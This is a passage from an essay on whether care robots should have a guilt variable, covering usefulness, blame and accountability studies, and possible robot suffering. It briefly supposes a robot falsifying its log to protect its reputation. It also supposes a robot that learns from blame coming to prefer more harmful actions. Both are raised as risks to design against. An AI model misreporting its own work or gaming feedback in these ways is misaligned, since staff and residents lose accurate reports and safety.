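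Guilt wouldn't solve these problems. To compute guilt, a robot needs the same information it would need to apply a rule or a penalty term, including which norm applies, who is to blame and how much harm there was. In a situation the designer never thought of, the robot may not notice that it has done anything wrong. Guilt is more general only after the robot has registered a violation. One variable can then influence many later decisions, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for each, though somebody still has to choose which decisions the variable affects.

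Speed is another possible advantage. Scheutz points out that a robot often has no time to work out the best action, and that a quick evaluation can interrupt what it is doing and lead to a decision that is good enough. Suppose careful planning takes 8 seconds and finds an action worth 10 points, while a quick evaluation takes half a second and finds one worth 8. If each second of delay subtracts 1 point, the quick evaluation is better, by 7.5 points to 2, but if each second subtracts only 0.1 points, planning is better, by 9.2 to 7.95.

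A quick signal would be useful when a resident starts to fall or a visitor reaches into her drawer. An apology can nearly always wait 8 seconds. The need for speed is therefore a reason to give a robot something like alarm, and perhaps indignation, but hardly a reason to give it guilt.

Guilt's persistence is no advantage either, since a record of what the robot owes would last just as long.

The sceptic's claim that rules are easier to understand is weaker. Scheutz compares two robots that follow walls. One has a component for following walls, while the other has only components for moving forward and turning away from obstacles, and follows walls as a by-product. The two behave identically, but if an engineer wants a light to come on whenever the robot is following a wall, the change is trivial for the first robot and awkward for the second. Similarly, if the care robot's response to its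 own mistakes is spread over 30 rules, staff can't easily tell when it is responding to a mistake. They can read, log and limit a single variable. This is a good reason to have one, but it applies equally if the variable is called "outstanding obligations" rather than "guilt".

Only experiments can show whether a guilt variable improves a robot's behaviour. Scheutz predicts that affective mechanisms will help with some tasks and not others, and that there may be no general answer. A fair test would compare two robots with the same norms, sensors and memory, one with a guilt variable and one with separate rules. It would put them in situations that neither designer had seen. The Noe and DECIDE-SIM simulations included no such comparison.

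### Whether anything is at stake for the robot

Even a useful variable might not amount to guilt. Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, distinguish between keeping a robot's behaviour permissible and enabling it to interact morally with people. They use Arkin's design for military robots as an example of the first. They argue that only a robot capable of the second would have full moral autonomy, and that it would need a motivational component to ground its appraisals and its orientation towards itself.

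The reasoning is presumably that an appraisal evaluates an event against an agent's own concerns. If an agent has no concerns, nothing can go badly from its point of view, and it has nothing to feel guilty about. When Arkin's robot loses its bombs, the loss matters to the commander but not to the robot, which has no interest in keeping them.

Scheutz uses a distinction that suggests a way to meet this objection. A state is belief-like if the agent tends to change it to fit the world, and desire-like if the agent tends to change the world to fit it. The adaptor's guilt is mostly belief-like, because it rises to match the damage but the robot does nothing to repair that damage. The care robot's guilt would be desire-like if it kept the robot working until the resident had her apology, the staff had their report, and the next visit had happened on time. The robot would then have something at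 stake in a functional sense, whether or not it felt anything.

A critic could answer that the robot's concerns would really be the designer's. But people don't choose most of what they care about either, and much of it comes from their parents and teachers.

What the robot has at stake matters more for a care home. A robot that cared about its own reputation would have a motive to falsify the log after a late return. If its goal were that residents can rely on it, it would have a motive to keep the log accurate, so that staff could fix whatever had made it late. The designer should give it a goal like this, even if the result falls short of full moral autonomy. Gomila and Amengual note that autonomy is in tension with predictability, and a care home needs a predictable robot.

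### Whether machine guilt makes a robot accountable

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers took reasonable care and warned that it might attack the wrong targets, the commander didn't order the attack, and the machine can't suffer. Nobody seems to deserve punishment, which Sparrow considers an injustice to the dead. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that the robot itself could deserve it:

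1. Fixed rules can't cover everything that happens among people, so a useful robot has to learn from criticism.
2. To learn from criticism, it needs a state that represents what it did wrong and how serious that was, and that makes it revise how it evaluates its options. This state is "machine guilt", and it need not hurt.
3. An agent deserves blame if blame can do its usual job, which is to mark the act as wrong and get the agent to acknowledge it.
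4. Blame can do this job with a robot that has machine guilt. The robot can therefore deserve blame, and people can have reason to disable or destroy it as a way of condemning what it did.

This sets a low standard for deserving blame. A spam filter would nearly meet it by ranking its mistakes by seriousness, correcting itself and sending an apology. The Gradient also concedes that designers could make robots revise themselves as soon as someone tells them that they did wrong. Punishing such a robot would teach it nothing more, and would serve only to show the victims that people take the wrong seriously. The resident's family might think that switching off the robot for a week is a strange way to show this, especially if nobody else has time to bring her water.

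A guilty robot might also draw blame away from the people responsible for it. If the robot says it is sorry for being late, the resident may never ask who decided that clean corridors were worth so much.

People hold robots responsible to some extent. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. 
Some 65 percent of them held the robot accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable.

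Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 people read about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Overall, participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew what it was doing as they were for the employee or the company, even though they could have said instead that it merely "had information".

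Blame followed a different pattern. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they even blamed it less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented the harm, although this difference was only just significant. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there is real harm, people look for a human who is responsible. That would be reassuring, but the participants answered questions only about Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they blamed anyone else. It also can't show whether expressing guilt would change how much people blame a robot, because Jarvis expressed none.

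Lee and colleagues found that the guilt expressed by the robot in the mining story had no consistent effect on blame or punishment. In the two online experiments, people rated how much the robot deserved each for the deaths, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7. The averages were 3.1 and 2.6 for blame, and 2.6 and 2.2 for punishment. Blame was higher in both experiments, which doesn't fit the title *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* very well. The title reflects the finding that people's views of the robot's mind predicted punishment better than they predicted blame. Lee and colleagues suggest that people punish robots for seeming to lack feelings, but in one of their analyses, the Americans who saw more feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more. In the laboratory, people's views of the robot's mind predicted neither blame nor punishment.

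Lee and colleagues also asked only about the robot's blame, so the danger that its guilt would shield its makers from blame remains untested. The Gradient mentions a proposal to make commanders liable for whatever harm their robots do, and the care home could guard against this danger by accepting similar liability. The robot's apology could also name the person in charge. It could tell the resident that it was late because it took a cleaning job, that the manager decides which jobs it may take, and how to complain.

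Stuart and Kneer point out a further risk. If people blame a robot less when it does more harm, a robot that learns from blame could learn to prefer the more harmful action. The machine guilt that The Gradient describes would be vulnerable to this because it depends on criticism. Guilt that depends on the robot's own assessment of what happened would be less vulnerable.

The argument for punishing robots concerns an internal variable, while the worry about shielding their makers mostly concerns displays, since people can respond only to what the robot shows them. Accountability also affects what the robot can say in indignation, because people who scold others are normally open to being scolded themselves. If nobody can meaningfully blame the robot, it's doubtful that it has the right to tell the visitor he should be ashamed, though it can still tell him that the purse isn't his.

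### If the guilt were felt

Guilt is unpleasant for people. If it were also unpleasant for robots, every blameworthy late return would add some suffering to the world. This objection applies only to felt guilt, and it is serious because a variable representing guilt could make the robot apologise and plan better without the suffering.

Scheutz doesn't think that being made of silicon would protect a robot from suffering. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that worked the same way, it would be odd to conclude that the person could no longer suffer. The Gradient suggests avoiding pain by leaving out the mechanisms with which animals detect extreme heat, pressure and harmful chemicals. That might prevent burns from hurting, but people can feel guilty without any such physical stimulus, so it wouldn't guarantee that a robot's guilt would be painless.

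CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is unsure whether its model Claude has moral status, and that in October 2026 it banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, though only in extreme cases. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs feel nothing, and that one trained to think it might have feelings and rights could be impossible to control. He has since ruled out a similar policy at Microsoft while he is there, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

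Whether Anthropic or Suleyman is right, the care robot's designer shouldn't try to make the robot feel guilty or train it to say that it does. If Anthropic is right to be unsure, trying to make it feel guilty might create suffering. If Suleyman is right, a robot's claim to suffer is false, and training the robot to make such claims makes it harder to control.

Even a small chance that robots suffer could matter if there were many of them. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 robots each spend two hours a day in a guilty state, and there is a 1 percent chance that robots feel this state. The expected amount of felt guilt is then 200 hours a day. Felt guilt would give residents nothing that an unfelt variable couldn't, unless Scheutz is right about the benefits of mutual attachment.

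A designer may not be able to rule out guilt just by leaving it out of the program. Scheutz draws on Aaron Sloman's idea that some emotions emerge in any system complex enough to monitor its own thinking. On this account, guilt involves thoughts of a past episode that keep interrupting what the system is trying to do. Computers already get into bad states that nobody designed. For example, a computer that is short of memory can spend so much time moving data around that it gets little done. An operating system can detect this and suspend some tasks until the computer recovers.

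The care robot could have a similar safeguard. If the late return keeps interrupting its rounds after it has apologised, reported the delay and made its next visit on time, the program should keep the record but stop the interruptions. The robot would then be more attentive to residents, and if it did feel anything, its guilt would end.
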